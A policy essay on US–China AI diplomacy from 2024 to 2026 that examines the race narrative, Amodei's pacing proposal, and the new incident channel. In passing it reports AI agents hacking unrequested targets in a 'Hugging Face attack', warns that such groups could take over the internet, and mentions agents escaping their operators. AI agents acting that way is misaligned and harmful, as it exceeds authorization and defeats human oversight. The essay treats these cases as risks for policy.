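A larger lead also seems unlikely to make China more willing to agree. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting strategic missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. One case can't settle the matter, but a country far behind may fear that an agreement would keep it behind permanently. So this version of the argument mostly fails as a reason to wait, though the fear of undetected cheating is still a serious reason.

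### How the view became policy

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a reference to the project that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. AGI means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

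*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, relied on private companies rather than a single state project. The administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and to promote exports of American AI technology. Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead partly so that the United States would have time to be careful later, but in official versions of the argument the lead became much more of a goal in itself.

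The administration's language grew stronger in September 2026. Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump responded the next day, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), by blaming unnamed "negative forces" for warning about things he said would not happen. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and he suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. Asked whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but said losing the American edge would threaten national security.

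The administration still talked to China. Three days after Trump's remarks, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks". In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

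After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. He told CNBC that this had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using.

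The administration has therefore accepted at least one red line before winning. It seems willing to discuss limits that don't threaten the lead, but not to accept those that do. It has not said how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic gives a target of 12 to 24 months, whereas Trump wants to stay ahead. Without a figure, Washington would not have to reconsider a pause however large its lead became, so "lead first" could easily mean that limits on capability never come.

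### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei wants both to protect the lead and to slow AI development. His company, Anthropic, has pressed for protecting the lead for some time. In the company's Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei still thought in January 2026 that slowing AI was essentially impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies stopped.

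By September, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of AI agents had cooperated to hack targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time.

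He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

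Anthropic has committed to taking the first step on its own. Puel calls this the first time a lab has promised to act unilaterally, but considers the measures modest. They do not reduce the US lead, since evaluators can work inside a lab while it trains models at full speed.

The later steps are more demanding. Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, and that even an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of three to seven months is too short to provide that time. Even if the lead were the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, the extra work would use up most or all of it. To stay ahead, the United States would need China to slow down too, either by agreement or because Chinese labs depend on American chips and models. On Amodei's figures, coordination with China is close to a requirement unless export controls slow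 Chinese labs far more than they have so far.

The controls may still make coordination harder. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Three days later Xi was still calling for cooperation on safety, and he and Trump reached their understanding on military AI, so the new restrictions did not end the talks. But keeping humans involved in military decisions is a small concession for Beijing, and a limit on training would be a much larger one for a country that Washington was also trying to deprive of chips.

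## The case for talks without binding limits, and the talks since 2024

Some analysts disagree both with those who want a promise from China now and with those who would postpone one while the US pursues its lead. They think the two countries can't reach a binding agreement for now, whoever is ahead. They want the two governments to talk regularly about the dangers of AI, share some of what they know about reducing them, and leave commitments for later. Washington and Beijing have mostly done something like this. Since 2024 they have agreed on a few statements and on channels for talks, but nothing they have published limits what either country's labs may develop.

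### Safety in parallel

Sheehan calls his version of this position "AI safety in parallel", meaning that each country reduces risks for its own reasons. He expects the most important decisions to be domestic. Meetings would mainly help each side get better at safety work and see what precautions the other takes.

In those meetings, officials would exchange warnings about new threats and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering a new pathogen or deliberately evading a human operator. Less sensitive subjects could go to Track II dialogues, in which scientists, former officials and others meet without representing their governments. Sheehan admits that learning to test for an ability can be close to learning to build it. He would weigh how much each technique improves safety against how much it improves capability, and thinks one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more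 capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. If the technical details seemed too risky to share, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing.

Sheehan also hopes that regular contact would relieve some of the pressure to race. Officials in each country who know nothing about the other's testing will tend to assume the worst, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. He doesn't expect either side to believe the other's assurances, but he thinks a long discussion often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards. That seems right, but such a discussion is a better test of competence than of intentions. A government may understand a danger well and still let a lab release a model because a rival is close behind. Sheehan accepts this, and would combine what officials learn with an analysis of the other country's interests.

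Sheehan opposes turning the talks into a negotiation over chips. China might offer to do more on safety in exchange for looser American export controls, and he thinks the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want nothing else. He argues that even the leading researchers don't know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so safety work will require years of solving new problems, and a government that does it only as a concession to a rival will do it badly. Such a trade would also give Beijing a reason to withhold safety work until Washington loosened the controls.

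This argument works for research and testing, whose value depends on how hard people try, but less well for limits that an outsider can check. A country can obey a cap on the size of training runs without believing in it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed whole classes of missiles under a 1987 treaty while they still regarded each other as enemies. So Sheehan gives a good reason not to trade chips for a general promise to be safer, but he doesn't show that trading them for a verifiable cap would be a mistake. He would presumably answer that nobody is offering such a cap, since he thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible now.

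### What to discuss, and what to leave out

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution in Washington, take up Sheehan's idea and make it narrower. They want technical experts from government agencies in both countries to meet often and compare their methods. Neither side would adopt a test or restrain its labs in return for something from the other. The agenda would begin with a short list of risks:

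- models that help people attack computer systems;
- models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use;
- unreliable models whose mistakes or defective code could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure.

Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might eventually join the agenda, but only after a gradual process had restored "a minimum level of trust". They differ here from Sheehan, who thinks trust between the two countries is neither realistic nor necessary. They also don't explain how anyone would know the minimum had been reached, so a government that disliked red lines could postpone them indefinitely.

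Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, had wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, who follows the industry, thought the two governments could set up a way to manage crises and define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July 2026 that both proposals went beyond what anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Ten weeks later the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they did not define any red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander were therefore too pessimistic about crisis management, though so far they have been right about limits.

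Like Sheehan, they would keep export controls off the agenda. In their view, Washington should not offer chips in exchange for cooperation on safety or use safety talks to hold back Chinese models. They would also leave out of the talks Chinese access to the best American models and any pressure on China to restrict open-weight releases. Beijing would see such pressure as an attack on its industry, they argue, and the United States places no restrictions on its own open models.

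Excluding open-weight policy is sensible diplomacy, but it takes away much of what the talks could achieve. Bessent said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but a criminal group can download an open-weight model, and nearly all Chinese models are open. If American officials cannot ask China to hold back a dangerous release, the two sides have to rely on safeguards that still work when anyone can alter the model. MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge that building such safeguards is an unsolved technical problem.

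*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, examines how much China could learn from each subject on the agenda about building better AI. Safety research can help with this in several ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can train a model to support freedom and equality, or to support Communist Party ideology. Tests of a model's hacking ability can help train another model to hack. Studies of how models work internally have in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer, and efficiency is especially valuable to developers short of advanced chips.

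Even a technique that only made AI safer might encourage China to use AI in riskier places. RAND compares this to permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan, partly because American policymakers feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it felt more confident of controlling them. RAND also draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made cooperation easier when the need arose, so contact with Chinese experts now might be useful later even if it produces little at first.

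RAND concludes that it is safer to discuss less technical subjects, such as risk management procedures, lessons from running a safety institute, incident reports and definitions of red lines. On some of these, American officials might gain more than they give. When RAND wrote in January 2025, all three Chinese AI regulations in force required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still discussing how to design it.

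RAND therefore places red lines among the easier topics, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander place them near the end. They disagree less than this suggests, because RAND means a description of the point at which a model's abilities or behaviour should cause greater concern, while MacCarthy and Schonander mean a restriction. Officials could draft the description in their first few meetings without committing anyone to act on it. Doing so would reveal little and would save months if the two countries later wanted a limit, so it looks like one of the best uses of early talks.

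Sheehan and RAND disagree more seriously about testing. He thinks sharing approaches to testing could be one of the most valuable results of engagement, while RAND warns that some tests can also be used as training material. His rule of weighing a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability is sensible, but it requires estimating both before sharing the technique, and researchers often discover the commercial uses of a safety technique only later. American secrets may be less valuable now that Chinese models are only months behind. RAND anticipated a similar point and replied that even a lead of months could be important if progress became much faster.

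### Whether talks can keep up

A gradual process may be far too slow. If Amodei or Pachocki is right about how little time is left, the danger will arrive before officials finish several years of building confidence.

Sheehan largely concedes the point, writing that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and that the two countries would then need to adapt quickly. But he argues that they have to start somewhere, and that talks beginning with unrealistic goals may fail altogether.

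He is right that modest talks are not delaying a stronger agreement, because neither government has offered one. His promise to adapt is less reassuring, because nothing in his plan would oblige anyone to change course and the two governments have not moved fast so far. They held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024 and did not hold another round until September 2026. Frontier models changed enormously in those 28 months. The plan would be stronger if the experts used their meetings to prepare definitions and inspection methods, so that leaders who became alarmed would have terms ready to sign.

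Sheehan's approach also needs each government to act at home. As of September, the United States had still not published its framework for frontier models, so American officials had little to describe to their Chinese counterparts.

### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024–2026

The official record supports the view that binding limits were unachievable. It contains much less evidence that talks make AI safer, because neither government has published a testing method or threat warning it received from the other.

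The Geneva talks of May 2024 went badly, partly because the two delegations had different expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Chhabra later joined Anthropic and gave the Senate testimony on chips. The Americans wanted to discuss AI risks, including military ones, but the conversation moved to politics and trade. The two sides issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the American side said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The Biden administration left office without a second round.

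Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made more progress in Lima that November, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander treat this as a model for later understandings. They say each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge and would have done so anyway, and the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. This explains why the statement was possible and why it changed so little. It restricted one use of AI that neither government was known to want, included no inspections, and left both free to build any model they liked.

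When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, they focused mainly on a truce in their trade war. According to the Chinese account, Xi listed AI as a possible field for cooperation, alongside telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The two leaders did not set up a dialogue on AI.

Interest in talks revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Project Glasswing, the company's programme for repairing flaws the model had found, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for the movement to restart talks. The announcement gave both governments a new reason to worry about each other and a reason to worry about criminals.

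Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. Afterwards Bessent said the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. On 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, but he did not confirm the aim Bessent had announced.

### The September talks

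Reuters reported in July that the two sides planned to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says this would be the first dialogue on AI since Trump returned to office. In early September, Reuters added that Bessent would lead the American side, according to *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), an article on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网. A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm the plan on 7 September, and the spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two countries were in communication about AI.

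The state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), had been more forthcoming in its post. It set two conditions: the talks should deal only with genuine security threats, and Washington should submit its own labs to investigation and outside audits before asking China for limits.

The first condition is reasonable, but either side could use it to dismiss an unwelcome subject as mere competition. The second has some merit, because the July hacks involved American models, and a government that wants inspections abroad should be willing to accept some at home. But Beijing could also use it to delay, since it could always say that the audits were not good enough. China joined the talks without a published American commitment on audits or an agreed definition of a security threat. CCTV's conditions were therefore probably Beijing's terms for accepting limits, or an opening position, rather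 than terms for joining the talks.

The talks took place in New York shortly before the summit, as part of an eighth round of trade consultations. He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, called them the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He listed subjects such as tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council, but did not describe the substance of the AI discussion.

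Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander had hoped to avoid this setting. Officials who negotiate over tariffs, rare earths and chips can easily start to treat AI safety as one more thing to trade. There is no public sign that they did so in September, and Washington tightened its chip controls two months later. But the risk will remain as long as trade officials run the talks, and other people are better placed to compare tests for dangerous capabilities.

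Trump lowered expectations on the morning of 24 September, saying that AI would be a big topic with Xi but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). US officials had nevertheless announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The administration apparently did not regard a line of communication as a guardrail, which helps explain why it could accept the incident line.

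### Two texts and an incident channel

Each government published its own account of the summit. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council, or cabinet, published a list of eight outcomes, which also appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together, are only three sentences long and nearly identical. They differ in these details:

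| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in dates is minor, though the American wording would also have allowed a meeting in October. The difference in names could cause more trouble. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese list used "AI" throughout. Researchers use the term more narrowly, and by their definition an "SI incident" could not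 have happened yet. The ambiguity is unlikely to confuse anyone about the purpose of a telephone line, but in an agreement that restricted superintelligence, the definition would determine which models the labs could build.

Both texts commit the countries only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Foreign minister Wang Yi went a little further, saying the two leaders had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue mechanisms and to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Joint prevention would require the two countries to act, but neither written passage commits them to it.

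The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks so far. It resembles the "red phone" that the Center for American Progress proposed, and Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on it in the meetings before the summit. If AI agents escaped their operators and began attacking systems in the other country, a warning could keep the victims from mistaking the attack for a deliberate act by a foreign government. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A hack like the one OpenAI's models carried out in July might or might not qualify.

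The published passages also do not assign the channel to an office in either country. Bessent led the American side in the talks, but the Treasury will not necessarily be the American contact. MacCarthy and Schonander had heard a rumour in July that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, to the first meeting, and worried that this would make the meeting political. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a brief item on a Chinese financial news site.

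These details largely determine whether a hotline works. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow specified the equipment and even the route of the cable. Washington and Beijing have had military lines for years, yet China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel could fail in the same way without named staff who understand the technology and are ready to answer. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the published texts don't specify how that arrangement would relate to the AI channel.

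Beijing treats the AI dialogue as part of its wider relationship with Washington. In May the two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that on 28 September Guo said China was ready to keep talking through the AI dialogue and that doing so was part of building this relationship. He also repeated China's view that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Because the dialogue is tied to the wider relationship, a dispute about something else could end it. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control consultations to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

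It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the exchange of testing methods as a future event. Trump and Xi discussed AI nine days later, and either government could count that conversation as the promised exchange. But it is a poor substitute for the meeting of technical experts that Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander had in mind.

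### Shenzhen and military decisions

At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump later told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. His tone had changed since September, when he wanted to leave things as they were. But without a definition, "minimum guardrails" does not commit either country to anything.

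Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account the next day, but his wording shifted during the interview. AsiaOne quotes him as first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that no major military operation should be "launched" without a human involved.

The broadest of these rules would apply to a drone that chose its own target in the middle of a battle. The narrowest would require a person to take part in starting an operation, but might let machines make every decision after that. The word "involved" is also weaker than the "human control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, since a person who approves a long list of targets without reading it is still involved. The new understanding covers many more weapons than the nuclear statement did, but is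 much vaguer about what people must do.

Beijing may also understand the agreement differently from Bessent. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but Xinhua reported it as a general principle and did not mention military decisions. On any of these readings, the two leaders agreed to limit how armed forces use AI, with no means of verifying it, and left the labs free to develop what they like. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would give them an early chance to put the understanding in writing.

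## Is there a US–China race to build advanced AI?

American officials who want to protect the US lead in AI generally assume that China is racing them. In June 2026, Ryan Hass, host of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Hass said the Trump administration often uses this language to explain its drive to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies.

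Critics object to the language on three grounds, which people often run together:

- China is not trying to be first to AGI or superintelligence, and the companies racing to build it are mostly American.
- AI is unlike a stockpile of weapons, because both countries can gain from it together or lose together.
- Companies and politicians use talk of a race to defeat regulation, and the talk may bring about the race it describes.

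Each of these claims could be true without the others. Even if the Chinese government announced a crash programme to build superintelligence, American companies might be exaggerating the threat to avoid regulation, and both countries might lose control of what they built.

### China's plans for AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, is a leading critic of the idea that China is racing. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), argues that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". He finds the strong version of the race story, in which the first country to build AGI gains lasting dominance, almost only in the West. In his view, the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He accepts that AI might eventually give its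 leading developer a lasting advantage, but disputes that China is racing to build AGI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. The advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Manhattan Project-style effort. The leaders mainly wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing, but they rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

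The Chinese government's published plans mostly support this account. In 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing a race to that plan. Its goal is competitive, but a country can lead an industry without being first to AGI. The later AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI across industries to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems.

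The Five-Year Plan that Beijing released in March 2026 does mention AGI, committing to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that the government has not committed to any particular approach. That seems right, but the plan still shows more interest in AGI than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described a year earlier. However, the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who endorses it may only mean a tool with many uses.

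Specialists disagree about how important AGI is to China's AI strategy. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI, although they are developing everything from chips to foundation models and applications. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, agree that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but deny that China has played down AGI. Both views could be partly right, since a government can fund AGI research without making it central to its strategy.

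### Spending and chips

American companies spend far more on advanced AI than Chinese ones. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. China's Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Amadori and colleagues mention a plan by the state-owned Bank of China to put 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) into AI and robotics. None of these figures separates frontier training from wider adoption, since the same data centre can train a model and then run it for customers. But the gap is so large that China can hardly be matching the American effort.

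Low spending doesn't prove low ambition, though. Chan thinks Chinese labs focus on efficiency partly because export controls and weaker finances leave them little choice. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the embargo on advanced chips was. Efficiency can also help labs compete at the frontier with fewer chips. Chan says DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning while probably using far less computing power, though he thinks distillation may explain part of such results.

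Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is better evidence of its priorities. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to favour its own chip makers. A government sprinting to build AGI would probably have bought every chip it could get. Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, which any serious state-led effort to build AGI would require, according to Transformer. These choices are strong evidence against a sprint. They are weaker evidence against a longer contest, because a country that expects to compete for decades has good reason to make its own chips.

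### What Chinese labs and scientists say about AGI

Several Chinese companies openly pursue AGI. Liang has made it DeepSeek's aim, Zhipu's leaders have voiced the same ambition, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it his company's primary objective. In September 2025 Wu went further and presented a plan for reaching superintelligence. Chan treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks about AGI much less than the American industry does, but they are important exceptions because DeepSeek and Alibaba are two of China's main developers.

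Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. If the government adopted their view, China could pursue AGI seriously while spending little on the very large training runs that American analysts watch for.

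The claim that only American companies are racing now looks too strong, because Chinese labs declare the same goal and release models a few months behind American ones. The critics have a much better case that the Chinese state has not adopted that goal.

### Xi's speech on human control

When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" (Xi 2026, *Full text*). China's main economic planning body had made much the same comparison in the *People's Daily*. The comparison suggests that Chinese leaders think of AI more as a technology that changes the whole economy than as a decisive weapon.

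On risk, Xi stressed the need to keep AI always under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). In the same passage, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The Associated Press report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) interprets this as a rebuke to the United States for restricting the sharing of technology. Xi also praised open-source development and asked for help for poorer countries. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists, describes the conference as a chance for Beijing to offer the world a different model of AI development.

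Xi's speech is weak evidence about whether China is racing. He was addressing an international audience and had an interest in presenting Washington as the obstacle to cooperation. A leader can also want both to keep AI under human control and to build the best AI first. The speech is more useful as a public commitment, because Chinese officials who favour safety work can quote it and American negotiators can ask what human control would require of a lab.

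### Whether "arms race" describes AI

Even if both countries were competing as hard as they could, "arms race" might be the wrong description. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, argued this in *Time* in 2023. She compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone can reach the riches by walking carefully, but if one person sprints, the ice may break under the whole crowd. Slowing down can then be the best choice even for someone who cares only about themselves.

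Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that neither country could win an AI arms race. Triolo later criticised American policymakers' faith that "choke point" technologies, such as advanced computing power, could hold China back, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

The US and China could both gain from AI, which is a better reason to reject the comparison with nuclear weapons than the possibility that both could lose. A new drug or a safer way of training models can help people in both countries, whichever lab develops it. The risk of shared loss doesn't distinguish AI from nuclear weapons, because both superpowers could have lost a nuclear war.

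People also mean different things by winning. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* contrasts military victory, which would justify guarding frontier systems closely, with economic victory, which is more like securing oil than building nuclear weapons. The US and Chinese governments could also both be ahead, each by its own measure. Turbov (2026), a researcher at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, writes that Washington judges leadership by computing scale, market value and benchmark scores, while Beijing looks at how widely public services and industries use AI.

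These objections are much weaker if a small lead can become permanent. Amadori and colleagues call the belief that it can the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters reason that once AI systems do most AI research, each competitor's speed of progress will depend mainly on the quality of its best system. The leader would then improve faster than everyone else, and its lead would grow until it could build weapons that neutralise its rivals' defences. A government that believed this would have to treat AI as a race, however much both sides could gain from sharing it.

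So far Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, which we would not expect if the doctrine were right. But AI has only recently begun to do a large part of the research, so the past gap may be a poor guide to the future one. Grace, Graylin and Triolo are probably right about today's AI, but it is much less clear that they would be right about superintelligence.

### How companies spread the idea of a race

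*When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines the part that companies played. It compares what technology executives and investors said about China from 2017 onwards, in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, with what they were asking for at the time. It also traces the money and careers that linked companies, foundations and think tanks to the officials who made policy. One of the four authors, a journalist, set out much of the argument in Transformer.

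Several of the examples are striking:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition in the United States would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
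- In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website.
- In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

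The companies wanted different policies, but each could present its own as the way to beat China. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military, wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, and Nvidia wanted looser ones. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. Executives may benefit from saying this even if they believe it.

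This kind of history can show who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but not that Washington would have acted differently without them, because officials had their own reasons to worry about Chinese power. The case for racing to control advanced AI also came partly from people who feared the technology, not only from companies seeking contracts or lighter rules. Some of the people behind the Biden administration's chip controls had worked on catastrophic risk, including Jason Matheny, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Triolo also traces the idea of computing power as a choke point to people working on AI alignment.

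Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy. Readers therefore have reason to look closely at its account of those think tanks, though the article does not flatter them.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Companies often cite the race as a reason the United States should not adopt safety rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the mixing of economic and security goals a critical asset for American AI firms, because it wins them support from their own government and possibly others. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban never became law.

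In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, does not dispute that there is a race. He criticizes what he calls "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win at AI. He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, if regulation slows developers substantially, and if being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions.

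His evidence on whether leads last is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Percentage gaps are a poor measure, but a lead of three to seven months supports the same conclusion. His evidence that regulation does little harm to innovation is weaker, because much of the research concerns environmental rules. Those studies generally found small effects on competitiveness, but a rule that delayed every new model might hurt an AI lab much more. China's experience is probably better evidence, since its detailed rules have not dramatically slowed its labs.

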